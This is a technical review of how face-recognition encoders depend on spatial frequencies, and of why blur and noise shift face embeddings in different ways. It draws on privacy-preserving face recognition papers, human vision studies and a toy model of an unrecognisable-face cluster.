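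The bands also differ greatly in energy. In typical photographs, the strength of a pattern falls roughly in inverse proportion to its frequency. By that rule, the band from 1 to 8 cycles has more than fifteen times the energy of the band from 49 to 56, so removing the lower band changes the picture far more. The bands are equally wide in cycles, but the range from 1 to 28 spans almost five octaves (doublings of frequency) and the range from 28 to 56 spans only one. Part of the advantage of low frequencies therefore comes from how Huber and Damer divided the spectrum.

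Another limitation, which Huber and colleagues point out, is that the encoders were not trained on band-filtered faces. A score may therefore fall because the filtered image differs from the training images, and only partly because it lacks useful information. For example, cutting a sharp-edged ring out of the frequency spectrum leaves visible ripples around the eyes and jaw.

Results from ordinary blurring and shrinking agree only in part. The best encoder in Kang and colleagues' test performed almost as well after pixelation removed all detail above 14 cycles, so coarse patterns are enough for easy pairs. But *Optimizing Image Preparation and Compression for Face Recognition within 1024 Bytes* (2026) reports that deleting the top 20% of frequencies from greyscale faces before strong compression clearly harmed recognition, so much that the researchers never built a colour version. The filter's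 ripples may have made the images harder to compress, so the missing detail may not be the only cause.

### Training without the strongest components

Filtered images are ordinary input for an encoder trained on them from the start. Developers of privacy systems have trained many such encoders, hoping to send a server something that a machine can recognise but a person can't. According to *FaceLinkGen* (2026), the main assumption behind most of these systems is that machines recognise faces from high frequencies, whereas people see mainly low ones.

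Mi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition Using Random Frequency Components*, built a system called PartialFace on this idea. They split each face into 64 cosine channels and discard the ten highest-energy channels, which hold at least 95% of the energy. They divide the other 54 into six groups of nine and give the encoder one random group per image, in both training and use. Each group carries less than 1% of the original energy. The table compares the result with an ArcFace encoder trained on whole photographs. The IJB figures are percentages of genuine pairs accepted at an FMR of one in 10,000, and the others are accuracies in per cent.

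| Test set | ArcFace, whole image | PartialFace, 9 of 64 channels |
|---|---|---|
| LFW | 99.77 | 99.80 |
| CFP-FP | 98.30 | 97.63 |
| CPLFW | 92.77 | 92.03 |
| IJB-B | 94.13 | 93.64 |
| IJB-C | 95.60 | 94.93 |

When an encoder always uses the same channels, its accuracy depends a good deal on which ones they are. In a smaller experiment, Mi and colleagues trained a separate encoder on each of the six groups. On IJB-B, these encoders accepted between 63.8% and 85.6% of genuine pairs, compared with 86.8% for an encoder trained on whole images. A single encoder trained on all six groups in turn accepted 85.8% on average. Some of that gain came from extra training samples, since the encoder accepted only 81.4% without them.

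The channels do not correspond to spatial frequencies of the face, so these figures don't establish that identity survives almost intact without the low frequencies. Mi and colleagues enlarge the crop eightfold before the cosine transform, so each 8-by-8 block covers a single original pixel. Even the slowest variation within a block is half a cycle per original pixel, or 56 cycles per crop width, which is the finest pattern a 112-pixel crop can hold. All the variation inside a block comes from the enlargement, which blends each pixel into its neighbours.

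With ordinary bilinear enlargement, every channel except the one for uniform brightness therefore records differences between neighbouring pixels, much as an edge detector does. These differences weaken coarse patterns without removing them. For example, the difference between a pixel's left and right neighbours scales a pattern of $f$ cycles in proportion to $|\sin(2\pi f/112)|$, so a pattern of 8 cycles keeps 43% of the peak strength and one of 16 cycles 78%.

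Mi and colleagues' own attack tests support this reading. They trained a network to reconstruct faces from the data that several privacy systems transmit. A standard encoder verified the faces reconstructed from DuetFace, an earlier system that keeps 54 of the 64 channels, with 96.5% accuracy. For PartialFace, accuracy was 65.4% (guessing gives 50%). The coarse layout of the face must therefore have been largely present in DuetFace's supposedly high-frequency channels.

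PartialFace thus shows that an encoder can recognise faces without absolute brightness and with very little signal energy. Its successor MinusFace, described in *Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition Using Trainable Feature Subtraction* (2024), supports a similar conclusion. It trains a network to regenerate the visible face, subtracts the regenerated version from the original and recognises people with high accuracy from what remains. Neither paper tests what happens when an encoder loses every pattern below 10 or 20 cycles per face width. The results also give little evidence of what an ordinary encoder uses, because these encoders were trained on edges and had to rely on them.

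### The human band of 8 to 16 cycles

Keil, Lapedriza and colleagues (2008), in *Preferred Spatial Frequencies for Human Face Processing*, summarise research on human vision as showing a preference for 8 to 16 cycles per face, in a band about two octaves wide. The range from 8 to 16 spans only one octave, but the two figures are compatible if that range describes where the centre of the band lies. For example, a two-octave band centred on 11 cycles would run from 5.5 to 22.

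The estimate depends heavily on the method. Gold, Bennett and Sekuler (1999), in *Identification of band-pass filtered letters and faces by human and ideal observers*, collected earlier results, among them these:

| How the experimenters altered the faces | Result, in cycles per face width |
|---|---|
| Low-pass and high-pass filters, pixelation | accuracy changes most between 8 and 16 |
| Low-pass filter, Gaussian blur, pixelation | accuracy rises steeply between 5.5 and 10.5 |
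| Pixelation alone | accuracy drops steeply between 9 and 7.5 |
| Striped patterns laid over the face | 17.6 interferes most |
| Filters passing a band of 1.5 octaves | accuracy peaks between 20 and 25 |

The familiar figure comes from the first row. It marks the range where adding or removing detail changes accuracy fastest, which is not necessarily the range that works best alone. Frequencies outside that range are also useful. Fiorentini, Maffei and Sandini (1983), in *The role of high spatial frequencies in face perception*, showed people faces with no detail finer than 15 cycles per face width. Participants recognised faces containing only frequencies above 8 cycles almost as accurately as faces containing only frequencies below 8. When the split was at 5 cycles, they recognised the faces with the higher frequencies much more accurately.

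Low accuracy in a frequency band can mean that people fail to use the information in it or that it contains none. Gold and colleagues separated these possibilities with an ideal observer, a program that makes the best possible use of the image. They photographed ten people the subjects knew well, filtered the pictures and added noise. The program compared each noisy picture with all ten filtered originals and chose the best match. Human efficiency was the contrast energy the program needed divided by the energy a person needed for the same accuracy.

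The ideal-observer program could identify the faces in every band. With bands one octave wide, the only band in which both human subjects succeeded was centred on 17.5 cycles per face height (about 12 per face width), though one of them also succeeded in the next band down. With bands two octaves wide, three subjects failed only in the lowest band. They were most efficient at 6.2 cycles per face height (about 4.4 per face width), where they were roughly as efficient as with unfiltered faces. At 49.5 cycles per face height, their efficiency was lower by a factor of between 3 and 16. So identity information is present far outside the band that people use well, at least for telling ten known photographs apart. Recognising a person in a new photograph is harder, because the ideal observer can no longer rely on matching images pixel by pixel.

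Keil and colleagues measured how well 1,736 photographs of 55 people separated by identity as the images shrank, without using a trained encoder. Separation peaked at 37 by 37 pixels, about 16 cycles per face width. They take this as evidence that the human preference for certain spatial frequencies follows from the faces themselves. An earlier version of the work, *Face Recognition in the Machine Reveals Properties of Human Face Recognition*, put the peak at 22 by 22 pixels, or 8 to 10 cycles per face.

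The number of pictures may explain the shift. One of the measures requires inverting a matrix with a row for every pixel, which becomes unstable as the number of pixels approaches the number of pictures. The later peak was at 1,369 pixels with 1,736 pictures, and the earlier one was at 484 pixels with 520 to 640 pictures. A measure based on mutual information, which avoids the inversion, peaked at about the same sizes, so the effect may be partly real. Still, a peak that moves by almost a factor of two is weak evidence for a precise frequency band.

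### Sensitivity to noise in a band

Experimenters can measure sensitivity to spatial frequencies by adding noise to an intact face, one frequency band at a time. Näsänen (1999), in *Spatial frequency bandwidth used in the recognition of facial images*, measured how strong a face had to be, relative to narrow-band noise, for people to recognise it. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) applied the same idea to photographs of objects, with 14 people and 76 neural networks, and found that human performance depended on a band only one octave wide. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) added a single striped pattern to each image and recorded how much a network's output changed, averaged over many images. Repeating this for every pattern gives a map of the network's sensitivity. Both tests of networks used object classifiers,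 but the mapping method would work equally well on an encoder's embeddings.

Sensitivity can differ sharply from the influence that Huber and Damer measured. Suppose, as a simplification, that an encoder adds up contributions from all bands, each with its own weights $W_b$:

$$e=\sum_b W_b\,x_b$$

Removing a band changes the output by $W_b x_b$, while adding noise $n_b$ changes it by $W_b n_b$. If a fine band has a tenth of the amplitude of a coarse one but the encoder weights it five times as heavily, removing the fine band has half the effect of removing the coarse one, but equally strong noise has five times the effect. An encoder that barely reacts to the loss of fine detail may therefore still be very vulnerable to fine-grained noise.

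Networks also don't use all the available information. *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers* compared 18 object classifiers with ideal observers. Noise disrupted the networks most when it was in a middle band of spatial frequencies about two octaves wide, whereas the ideal observers depended most on the lowest frequencies.

The frequency band a network uses depends on its task and training. Song, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, found that VGG-Face, which was trained to identify people, used mainly low frequencies when judging gender, as human subjects did. That doesn't establish which frequencies it uses for identity. Jang and Tong (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Trained with a Developmental Sequence*, trained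 networks on images that started blurred and gradually became sharp. The network trained on faces kept its preference for low frequencies and its tolerance of blur, but the one trained on objects lost its tolerance once the images became sharp.

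## Why do noise and blur change the features differently?

A given blur always removes the same fine detail from a face, so it moves the embedding by a fixed amount. Noise adds a random pattern without removing any detail. Because the pattern is different in every photograph, mild noise scatters the embedding around its original position. Averaging several photographs reduces this scatter but not the shift caused by blur.

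### What happens to the image

Blurring multiplies the Fourier coefficient of each striped pattern by a number that depends only on the pattern's frequency. After Gaussian blur with a width of $b$ pixels, a pattern of $f$ cycles per pixel keeps this fraction of its amplitude:

$$H(f)=e^{-2\pi^2b^2f^2}$$

A pattern with 8 cycles across a 112-pixel crop has $f=8/112\approx0.071$. With $b=2$ the exponent is −0.40, so the pattern keeps 67% of its amplitude. A pattern with 16 cycles has an exponent four times as large and keeps 20%, and one with 28 cycles keeps only 0.7%.

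Independent pixel noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ has the same expected power at every frequency. In an image $N$ pixels wide, it adds $\sigma^2/N^2$ on average to the power of each Fourier coefficient. Faces have most of their power at low frequencies, so noise that is negligible relative to a coarse pattern can overwhelm a fine one.

The frequency at which noise and face are equally strong follows from two assumptions: that the brightness of the crop has a standard deviation of 0.2, and that amplitude falls in inverse proportion to frequency, as it roughly does in typical photographs. The crossover then lies at about $4.45/\sigma$ cycles per crop width. For the five noise levels in the benchmark by Kang and colleagues, this gives:

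| Noise $\sigma$ | Noise exceeds the face above |
|---|---|
| 0.08 | 56 cycles |
| 0.12 | 37 cycles |
| 0.18 | 25 cycles |
| 0.26 | 17 cycles |
| 0.38 | 12 cycles |

Faces have large areas of even skin and are probably smoother than the rule assumes, which would lower all five figures. Experiments on object classifiers are consistent with the general pattern. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) found that networks were least sensitive to noise at low frequencies, where photographs have the most power.

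In principle, software can undo a known blur by dividing each coefficient by $H(f)$. At 16 cycles, this multiplies both the coefficient and any noise in it by five. At 28 cycles the factor is about 140, which makes even the error from rounding pixel values to 256 levels as disruptive as noise with $\sigma=0.16$, so the detail is lost in practice.

Gaussian blur preserves the phase of every pattern, meaning the position of its light and dark stripes. *Blur Invariants for Image Recognition* (2023) describes hand-designed features that symmetric blur doesn't change. In a face test with Gaussian blur over a window of 125 by 125 pixels and noise about a third as strong as the signal, these features identified 91% of images, compared with 3% for an older blur-tolerant method and 99.5% for a neural network trained on blurred images. But the test images were degraded copies of the photographs in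 the database, so no method had to recognise a person in a new picture.

### From the image to the embedding

A small change to the image produces a roughly proportional change in the embedding $e$. The encoder's Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of these local sensitivities. For a 112-pixel colour crop it has 512 rows, one for each number in the embedding, and 37,632 columns, one for each pixel value. For weak noise $n$,

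$$e(x+n)\approx e(x)+Jn,\qquad \operatorname{Cov}(Jn)=\sigma^2JJ^{\mathsf T}$$

The average of $Jn$ is zero, since positive and negative noise values are equally likely. If a camera takes $K$ frames with independent noise, the average of their embeddings has covariance $\sigma^2JJ^{\mathsf T}/K$. Shot noise needs a small correction because its variance at each pixel is $x/\lambda$, so bright skin contributes more to the scatter than dark hair.

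Blur is a linear operation on the image, which a matrix $B$ can represent. The embedding moves by

$$e(Bx)-e(x)\approx J(B-I)x$$

This expression contains no random term, so ten frames with the same blur all have the same error, and so does their average. In a real video, motion blur may change direction from frame to frame. Averaging can then help a little, because each frame has lost somewhat different detail.

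Noise can change the features at any frequency the encoder is sensitive to, while blur can change them only at frequencies where the face has content. If an encoder relies mainly on coarse patterns, a blur that preserves those patterns can be nearly harmless even though fine noise is not.

To see what scatter does to a match score, take an embedding of length one and let noise add a displacement of typical length $d$, perpendicular to both the clean embedding and the gallery embedding. A genuine pair that scored $c_0$ without noise now scores about

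$$c\approx\frac{c_0}{\sqrt{1+d^2/K}}$$

With $d=1$, a single noisy frame keeps 71% of the original score, and the average of four keeps 89%.

Face encoders also provide some evidence for the fixed shift. If blur moves the features of two photographs in a similar direction, they should match each other better than a blurred photograph matches a sharp one. *Low-Resolution Face Recognition via Adaptable Instance-Relation Distillation* (2024) tested an ArcFace encoder trained on sharp faces, using LFW pictures shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. The encoder judged 84.1% of pairs correctly when both faces were small, and 80.7% when only one was. At 32 by 32 pixels, the figures were 95.6% and 88.3%. The direction of this difference is more reliable than its size, because two tables in the paper swap the results of two other models. Blurred photographs of different people may also move closer together, so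 higher similarity between blurred faces isn't purely a benefit.

### Where the linear approximation fails

Strong noise shifts the average embedding as well as scattering it. The next term of the approximation gives the size of the shift:

$$\mathbb E[e(x+n)]-e(x)\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i\frac{\partial^2e}{\partial x_i^2}$$

Averaging embeddings can't remove this part. Averaging the pixels of aligned frames before encoding works better because it reduces $\sigma^2$. But averaging poorly aligned frames blurs the face, and video compression can make the noise in neighbouring frames similar, so averaging removes less of it.

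Clipping lowers the contrast of every very noisy frame, and averaging a thousand of them doesn't restore it. Salt-and-pepper noise has a similar effect. If it destroys a share $p$ of the pixels, the mean of many frames approaches $(1-p)x+p/2$, a greyer version of the face. It also changes individual pixels by up to the full brightness range, which is far too much for a local approximation. Taking the median of the frames at each pixel works much better here, because it excludes the extreme values as long as most frames are intact there.

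The linear formula is also inaccurate for heavy blur, which changes the image so much that the sensitivities measured on the sharp face no longer apply.

### Through the layers of the network

Many filters in the first layer of an image network respond to edges. A very simple one subtracts the pixel on the left from the pixel on the right. The table gives its response on an evenly lit cheek and at an edge where brightness rises by 0.2:

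| Image | Even cheek | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0.20 |
| Blur, $b=2$ | 0 | 0.08 |
| Noise, $\sigma=0.18$ | 0 ± 0.25 | 0.20 ± 0.25 |

Blur weakens the response at real edges without creating false edges. Noise produces false edges all over the face, many of them stronger than the real one. Many networks then set negative responses to zero, so the positive and negative responses to noise no longer cancel out. The average response on the even cheek becomes 0.10, half the response to the clean edge, and the next layer receives a constant signal from noise that had an average of zero.

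Noise affects a wider filter less. Averaging the same subtraction over three rows, with the middle row counted twice, leaves the response to a vertical edge unchanged and reduces the noise from ±0.25 to ±0.16. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found this difference in trained networks. The first-layer filters of a standard AlexNet let Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.08$ through. An AlexNet trained against adversarial perturbations had smoother filters, which blocked most of the noise although the network had never trained on it. But Lopes and colleagues suspect that the low-pass filtering learned by classifiers trained with added noise also discards useful detail.

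*Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2016) compared the first and last convolutional layers of VGG-16, an object classifier. Blur changed the first layer's response slightly and the last layer's considerably. Noise activated many filters in the first layer. The last layer's response no longer looked noisy, but it was very different from the response to the clean image. This fits the simple filter above, but Dodge and Karam examined a single photograph of a cat and judged the differences by eye.

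By contrast, *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (2016) found that blur changed the activations of an ordinary network at every layer, including the early ones. The two findings may be compatible, because this study used strong defocus (a radius of 8 pixels) and converted activations to binary strings before comparing them, so a weak response that crosses the cut-off counts as much as a strong one. After the network was trained further on blurred images, its last pooling layer responded similarly to sharp and blurred versions, while the early layers still differed. The network had learned to compensate for blur in its later layers, perhaps because early filters cover too few pixels to distinguish a blurred edge from a naturally soft one.

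The effect of blur also depends on its strength. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) tested whether poor image quality could explain the differences in hidden-layer activations between real and generated pictures. Medium blur reproduced the full pattern of differences, but mild, one-pixel blur didn't.

Most of this evidence comes from object classifiers, but the same measurements would be easy to make on a face encoder. *Improving Image Classification Robustness through Selective CNN-Filters Fine-Tuning* (2019), for example, compares each filter's output on clean and distorted copies of the same image and ranks the filters by how much their outputs change.

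### Normalisation with the wrong statistics

Many networks rescale the output of each filter with batch normalisation. During training, the network records the mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ of the output $z$, and in use it applies the stored values to every new image:

$$\hat z=\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt v}$$

Later layers were trained on inputs with a mean of zero and a variance of one. Noise raises the variance and blur lowers it. For the simple subtraction filter, under the same assumptions about the face as before, the clean variance is about 0.035. Noise with $\sigma=0.18$ raises it to 0.10, nearly three times as much, while blur with $b=2$ cuts it to about 7% of the clean value. The next layer therefore receives signals that are much too strong under this noise and much too weak under this blur.

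Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested how much of the damage comes from these outdated statistics. They took a ResNet-50 object classifier, left its weights unchanged and recalculated the means and variances on corrupted images. Its corruption error, measured relative to AlexNet's, fell from 76.7% to 62.2%. When they used only one corrupted image and combined the new statistics with the old ones, the error still fell to 71.4%. The statistics shifted most in early and late layers that reduce the resolution of the feature maps.

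Outdated statistics are therefore one of several causes. Most of the error remained after the correction, and it barely helped or did slight harm in networks pretrained on 3.5 billion images. The evidence for faces is thinner. The same low-resolution study recalculated the statistics of an encoder for 16-pixel faces, which raised accuracy from 95.76% to 96.02% on LFW and from 79.85% to 80.45% on AgeDB. The LFW gain is about 16 pairs out of 6,000. This encoder had already trained on small faces, so its stored statistics were probably close to correct. An encoder trained only on sharp photographs might gain far more.

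### Do encoders rely too much on high-frequency phase?

Kang and colleagues attribute the damage from noise partly to the models' "over-reliance on high-frequency phase", which they say degrades how the network combines features from different layers.

Part of this is plausible, because noise does disturb phase, most strongly at high frequencies. If a pattern has $R$ times the power of the noise, and $R$ is well above one, the typical phase error is about $1/\sqrt{2R}$ radians. At $\sigma=0.18$, under the same assumptions about the face, this is 13 degrees at 8 cycles and 26 degrees at 16 cycles. Near 56 cycles, the positions of the stripes are close to random.

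But Kang and colleagues support the explanation only with a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map that places similar embeddings near each other. Such a plot can show that corrupted faces have moved, but not which frequencies moved them or whether phase or amplitude was responsible. The paper reports no experiment that separates these possibilities.

The reported accuracy figures are also evidence against encoders relying strongly on fine detail. The strongest pixelation barely affected the best encoder, which should have failed if it needed high-frequency phase to recognise people. More likely, encoders are sensitive to fine patterns but don't need them, so false patterns do more harm than missing ones.

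A direct test would be to swap the phases of a clean face image and its noisy copy, one frequency band at a time. If Kang and colleagues are right, restoring the clean phase in the high band alone should recover most of the match score, while restoring only the clean amplitude should recover little.

### Noise and blur at equal pixel error

A fair comparison would adjust noise and blur until both changed the pixels by the same amount, then measure how far the embeddings moved. No one appears to have published this experiment on faces. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* comes closest. It added striped patterns of different frequencies but equal strength to images, and found that ordinarily trained object classifiers were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The test doesn't cover blur, because it only added patterns and blur removes them.

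Existing face benchmarks let us roughly estimate the pixel error from blur and noise. Blur only removes contrast already in the face, so its root-mean-square pixel error can hardly exceed the standard deviation of the crop, which is 0.2 here. Under the inverse-frequency assumption, the error in Kang and colleagues' benchmark is about 0.12 for the mildest defocus and about 0.16 for the strongest. The error from Gaussian noise ranges from 0.08 to about 0.3 after clipping.

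At the highest severity, noise changes the pixels about twice as much as defocus does. Yet the encoder that Seo and colleagues tested was less accurate under defocus than under noise on all six of their test sets. ArcFace's accuracy falls below 90% at a defocus error of about 0.15, but at a noise error between 0.25 and 0.3. The 50-layer TopoFR falls below 90% at a noise error between 0.12 and 0.18, and at about the same defocus error. At equal pixel error, blur seems to harm ArcFace more than noise does, and to harm TopoFR about as much. If real faces are smoother than assumed, these defocus errors are overestimates, and blur is more harmful relative to noise than this comparison suggests.

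Their spectra may explain the difference. Only about a fifth of the power of white noise lies below 28 cycles, in the range that matters most to encoders, compared with about half of the error from Gaussian blur with $b=2$. All this is an estimate from accuracy figures, in tests that probably corrupted both photographs of each pair, and it can't replace measuring the embeddings directly.

### What smoothing a noisy face achieves

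Blurring a noisy photograph suppresses the noise, because neighbouring random values partly cancel. A Gaussian filter $b$ pixels wide reduces the standard deviation of the noise to about $\sigma/(2\sqrt\pi\,b)$, for widths of one pixel or more. It also blurs the face. For noise with $\sigma=0.18$ and the same assumed face, the root-mean-square errors are:

| Filter width | Noise left | Error from lost detail | Total |
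|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.180 | 0 | 0.180 |
| 1 pixel | 0.051 | 0.086 | 0.100 |
| 2 pixels | 0.025 | 0.119 | 0.122 |
| 3 pixels | 0.017 | 0.135 | 0.136 |

A narrow filter removes most of the noise at a moderate cost. Beyond one pixel, the extra detail lost outweighs the extra noise removed. In the embedding, smoothing exchanges random scatter for a fixed shift:

$$e(B(x+n))-e(x)\approx J(B-I)x+JBn$$

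The Wiener filter is the linear filter with the smallest expected pixel error. Let $S(f)$ be the average power of the face at a given frequency and $N(f)$ that of the noise. A filter that keeps a fraction $W$ of the amplitude leaves an expected squared error of $(1-W)^2S+W^2N$, where the first term is lost detail and the second is remaining noise. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives

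$$W(f)=\frac{S(f)}{S(f)+N(f)}$$

In the example above, the filter keeps 91% of the amplitude at 8 cycles, 70% at 16, 44% at 28 and 16% at 56. The total error is about 0.095, slightly lower than that of the best Gaussian filter in the table.

The filter that minimizes pixel error may not be the best one for preserving identity. Much of the power in $S(f)$ comes from lighting or from features that all faces share, such as dark eye sockets and a bright forehead. Designing a filter for recognition would require knowing how much power distinguishes one person from another at each frequency. Encoders do weight some frequencies more than others, but in the linear approximation this doesn't change the best $W$, because a larger weight multiplies both terms of the error at that frequency. The Wiener filter also weakens uncertain detail, which can make different people look more alike even as the pixel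 error falls. Finally, an encoder trained on sharp photographs may respond badly to the softened image, or may already suppress some of the noise itself.

In *A Fourier Perspective*, training an ImageNet object classifier with a low-pass filter in front of it raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 49.0%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 76.2% to 70.8%. Accuracy under defocus also rose, from 50.2% to 58.0%, presumably because the network had learned to manage without the detail that defocus removes. Placing a filter in front of an already trained face encoder wouldn't bring this improvement under defocus.

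Learned restoration networks, which can use knowledge of what faces look like, show the same asymmetry between noise and blur. Kang and colleagues tested three of them on corrupted LFW pictures. Averaged over 19 encoders, restoration raised accuracy under Gaussian noise by 4 to 9 points but lowered it under defocus by 1 to 8 points.

Combining several frames first reduces the need for smoothing. Averaging 16 aligned frames with independent noise divides $N(f)$ by 16, and the Wiener filter then keeps 93% of the amplitude at 28 cycles instead of 44%.

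## Where does the embedding go as a face becomes unrecognisable?

As a photograph of a face gets worse, its embedding moves away from those of the person's other photographs and towards those of other people's badly degraded photographs. These degraded photographs form the unrecognisable cluster, which is about as far from sharp faces as strangers are from each other. Comparing a poor photograph with a sharp one therefore mostly causes missed matches, whereas comparing two poor photographs can falsely match strangers.

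### Similarity to the original and to strangers

In *Probabilistic Face Embeddings*, Shi and Jain (2019) took one high-quality photograph of each person in LFW and degraded it step by step by widening a Gaussian blur, covering more of the face, or raising the standard deviation of Gaussian noise. At each step, they computed embeddings with a 64-layer encoder, trained with the AM-Softmax loss on the celebrity dataset MS-Celeb-1M, and measured the cosine similarity between each original and its degraded copy, and between degraded photographs of different people.

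At their strongest, all three degradations lowered the similarity between an original and its copy to about 0 and raised the similarity between different people to about 1, the reverse of what a match score should be.

Part of this result is trivial, because completely covered faces all produce the same picture, and an encoder always gives identical pictures identical embeddings. Shi and Jain point out that two copies of one image have a similarity of 1 even if the image contains no face. Extreme blur also makes pictures alike, since it leaves little more than a patch of skin colour. Noise is more informative, because two very noisy photographs with independent noise have almost no pixels in common. If strong noise only scattered embeddings at random, as mild noise does, photographs of different people would still have a similarity near 0. Their similarity instead rises towards 1, so the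 shift that strong noise causes in the average embedding must outweigh the scatter.

Shi and Jain then searched all possible pairs in IJB-A, a set of still images and video frames of 500 people, for the worst scores. The genuine pairs with the lowest similarity mostly combined a good image with a poor one, while the impostor pairs with the highest similarity combined two poor images. These pairs were selected for their extreme scores, so they show that both errors occur in natural photographs but not how often.

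### One cluster for several kinds of damage

Shi and Jain tested each degradation separately, so it was still unclear whether blurred and covered faces end up in the same place. Deng, Xiong and colleagues at Amazon looked at this directly in *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* (2021). (This Deng is not the Deng of ArcFace.) When they degraded photographs of eight celebrities with blur, occlusion and other corruptions, the embeddings moved to a single group, away from all eight people and from the overall centre of the recognisable faces. They had expected unrecognisable faces to lie along the borders between identities, with no particular relation to each other.

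That picture comes from a t-SNE map, which distorts distances, so a larger clustering test is better evidence. Deng, Xiong and colleagues took 10,000 faces from a training collection and corrupted 10% of them with Gaussian blur, motion blur, reduced resolution, rotation, affine distortion or occlusion, chosen at random. An algorithm then grouped the embeddings by distance alone. The different corruptions produced one large cluster of unrecognisable faces rather than a separate cluster for each type. This matters more than the cluster's size, which was over a hundred times that of any other, because the researchers had chosen the 10% share to make such a cluster larger than any one person's.

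Natural images gave a similar result. The researchers ran a face detector on WIDERFace, a collection of photographs for testing detectors, and clustered the faces it found. The largest cluster contained only unrecognisable faces, which looked quite different from each other. Some were dark, some were blurred and some were partly hidden.

The cluster is looser than Shi and Jain's curves suggest. Its average cosine distance was 0.39 for the artificially corrupted faces and 0.32 for WIDERFace, a similarity of 0.6 to 0.7, not 1. The paper doesn't make clear whether this distance is between members or from each member to the centre. If it is to the centre, two typical members have a similarity of only about 0.4 to 0.5. For WIDERFace, the algorithm added a face to a cluster if it was close to any single member, so faces at opposite ends of the cluster could be far apart.

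The cluster centres are more consistent. The centre from WIDERFace had a similarity of 0.95 to the centre from the artificially corrupted faces, and a third collection gave 0.96. So artificial and natural damage move embeddings in nearly the same average direction.

The corruptions listed for the 10,000-face test do not include noise or compression. Shi and Jain's curves show that noisy faces gather together, but not that they gather in the same place as blurred ones. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) provides some indirect evidence that the region takes in many unfamiliar inputs. It found that ImageNet pictures, which mostly show objects and animals, concentrate near one point in the feature space of a network trained on MS-Celeb-1M faces.

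### Why a single cluster?

According to Deng, Xiong and colleagues, degraded photographs of everyday objects usually group by appearance, with blurred pictures in one cluster and dark pictures in another. They say this from general experience and report no matching measurement for objects. They conjecture that faces behave differently because telling them apart is a fine-grained task. The differences between people are small, so a corruption that is minor for a dog-or-car classifier can push a face outside what the encoder has learned to distinguish.

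Similar clusters also appeared in two other fine-grained tasks, recognising pedestrians across cameras and matching photographs of clothes. This supports the conjecture only weakly, because all three tasks involve training a network to compare embeddings. A fair test would also apply the same procedure to a network trained on coarse categories.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023; not the Kang and colleagues of the face benchmark) give a more general explanation that doesn't depend on fine categories. They tested networks on eight datasets and found that, as inputs became less like the training data, the outputs often approached a constant close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. In small networks trained on digits and on ten types of object, unfamiliar images produced weaker signals in the later layers.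 The bias terms, fixed numbers that a layer adds whatever the input, then dominated the output.

For a face encoder in training, the best guess without seeing the picture would be an embedding equally similar to every person's class centre. A cluster far from all identities fits this description. The general explanation also covers the object pictures that cluster in a face network, which are unfamiliar but not degraded. It has exceptions, including adversarial inputs. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) also describes a regime in which outputs keep growing as inputs become stranger, but it describes the constant output as more dangerous in some respects, because a plausible value arouses less suspicion.

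An older observation may belong to the same process. Parde, Castillo and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Features and the Original Image*, examined 24,502 images of 500 people. The images nearest the centre of the feature space were uniformly poor, with extreme poses, covered faces, low contrast or low resolution, and quality rose with distance from the origin. Deng, Xiong and colleagues call this unrelated to their cluster, because they scale every embedding to length one. But suppose that an encoder's unscaled output is the sum of an identity signal of strength $a$ and a constant part of strength $k$:

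$$v=a\,u+k\,c$$

Here $u$ is the person's direction and $c$ is a direction everyone shares. When corruption weakens $a$, the output gets shorter, as Parde and colleagues observed. After scaling, its direction also turns towards $c$, as in the unrecognisable cluster. One cause could therefore produce both effects, although neither paper tests this.

### A toy model of the two errors

Scaling this output to length one gives a simple model of a degraded face. For person $i$,

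$$e_i=\cos\varphi\,u_i+\sin\varphi\,c$$

The angle $\varphi$ measures how far the embedding has turned from the person's own direction $u_i$ towards the common direction $c$, and $\tan\varphi=k/a$. It is $0°$ for a sharp face and $90°$ for a completely unrecognisable one. Under the model's assumptions, each $u_i$ is perpendicular to $c$ and to every other person's direction.

The embedding of an unrecognisable face can reasonably be approximated as perpendicular to those of recognisable faces. Deng, Xiong and colleagues found that, during training, unrecognisable faces stayed about as far from recognisable ones as strangers were from each other. In a good encoder, strangers have a similarity close to zero, which means their embeddings are nearly perpendicular. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) measured a median impostor similarity of about 0.001 with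 a recent transformer encoder, and 99.9% of impostor pairs scored below about 0.15.

Multiplying out the vectors gives three match scores:

$$u_i\cdot e_i=\cos\varphi,\qquad e_i\cdot e_j=\sin^2\varphi,\qquad u_j\cdot e_i=0$$

The first compares a sharp photograph with a degraded copy of itself, the second compares degraded photographs of two different people, and the third compares a degraded photograph of one person with a sharp photograph of another.

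| $\varphi$ | Same person, one degraded | Strangers, both degraded | Strangers, one degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 75° | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 90° | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The last row reproduces the end points of Shi and Jain's curves. Beyond about 52°, degraded photographs of two strangers are more similar to each other than either is to its own sharp original.

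If only the probe is blurred, genuine scores fall while impostor scores stay near zero, so the main error is a missed match. If both photographs are poor, their embeddings share a common direction, which raises the score whoever is in the pictures and can let two strangers pass the threshold.

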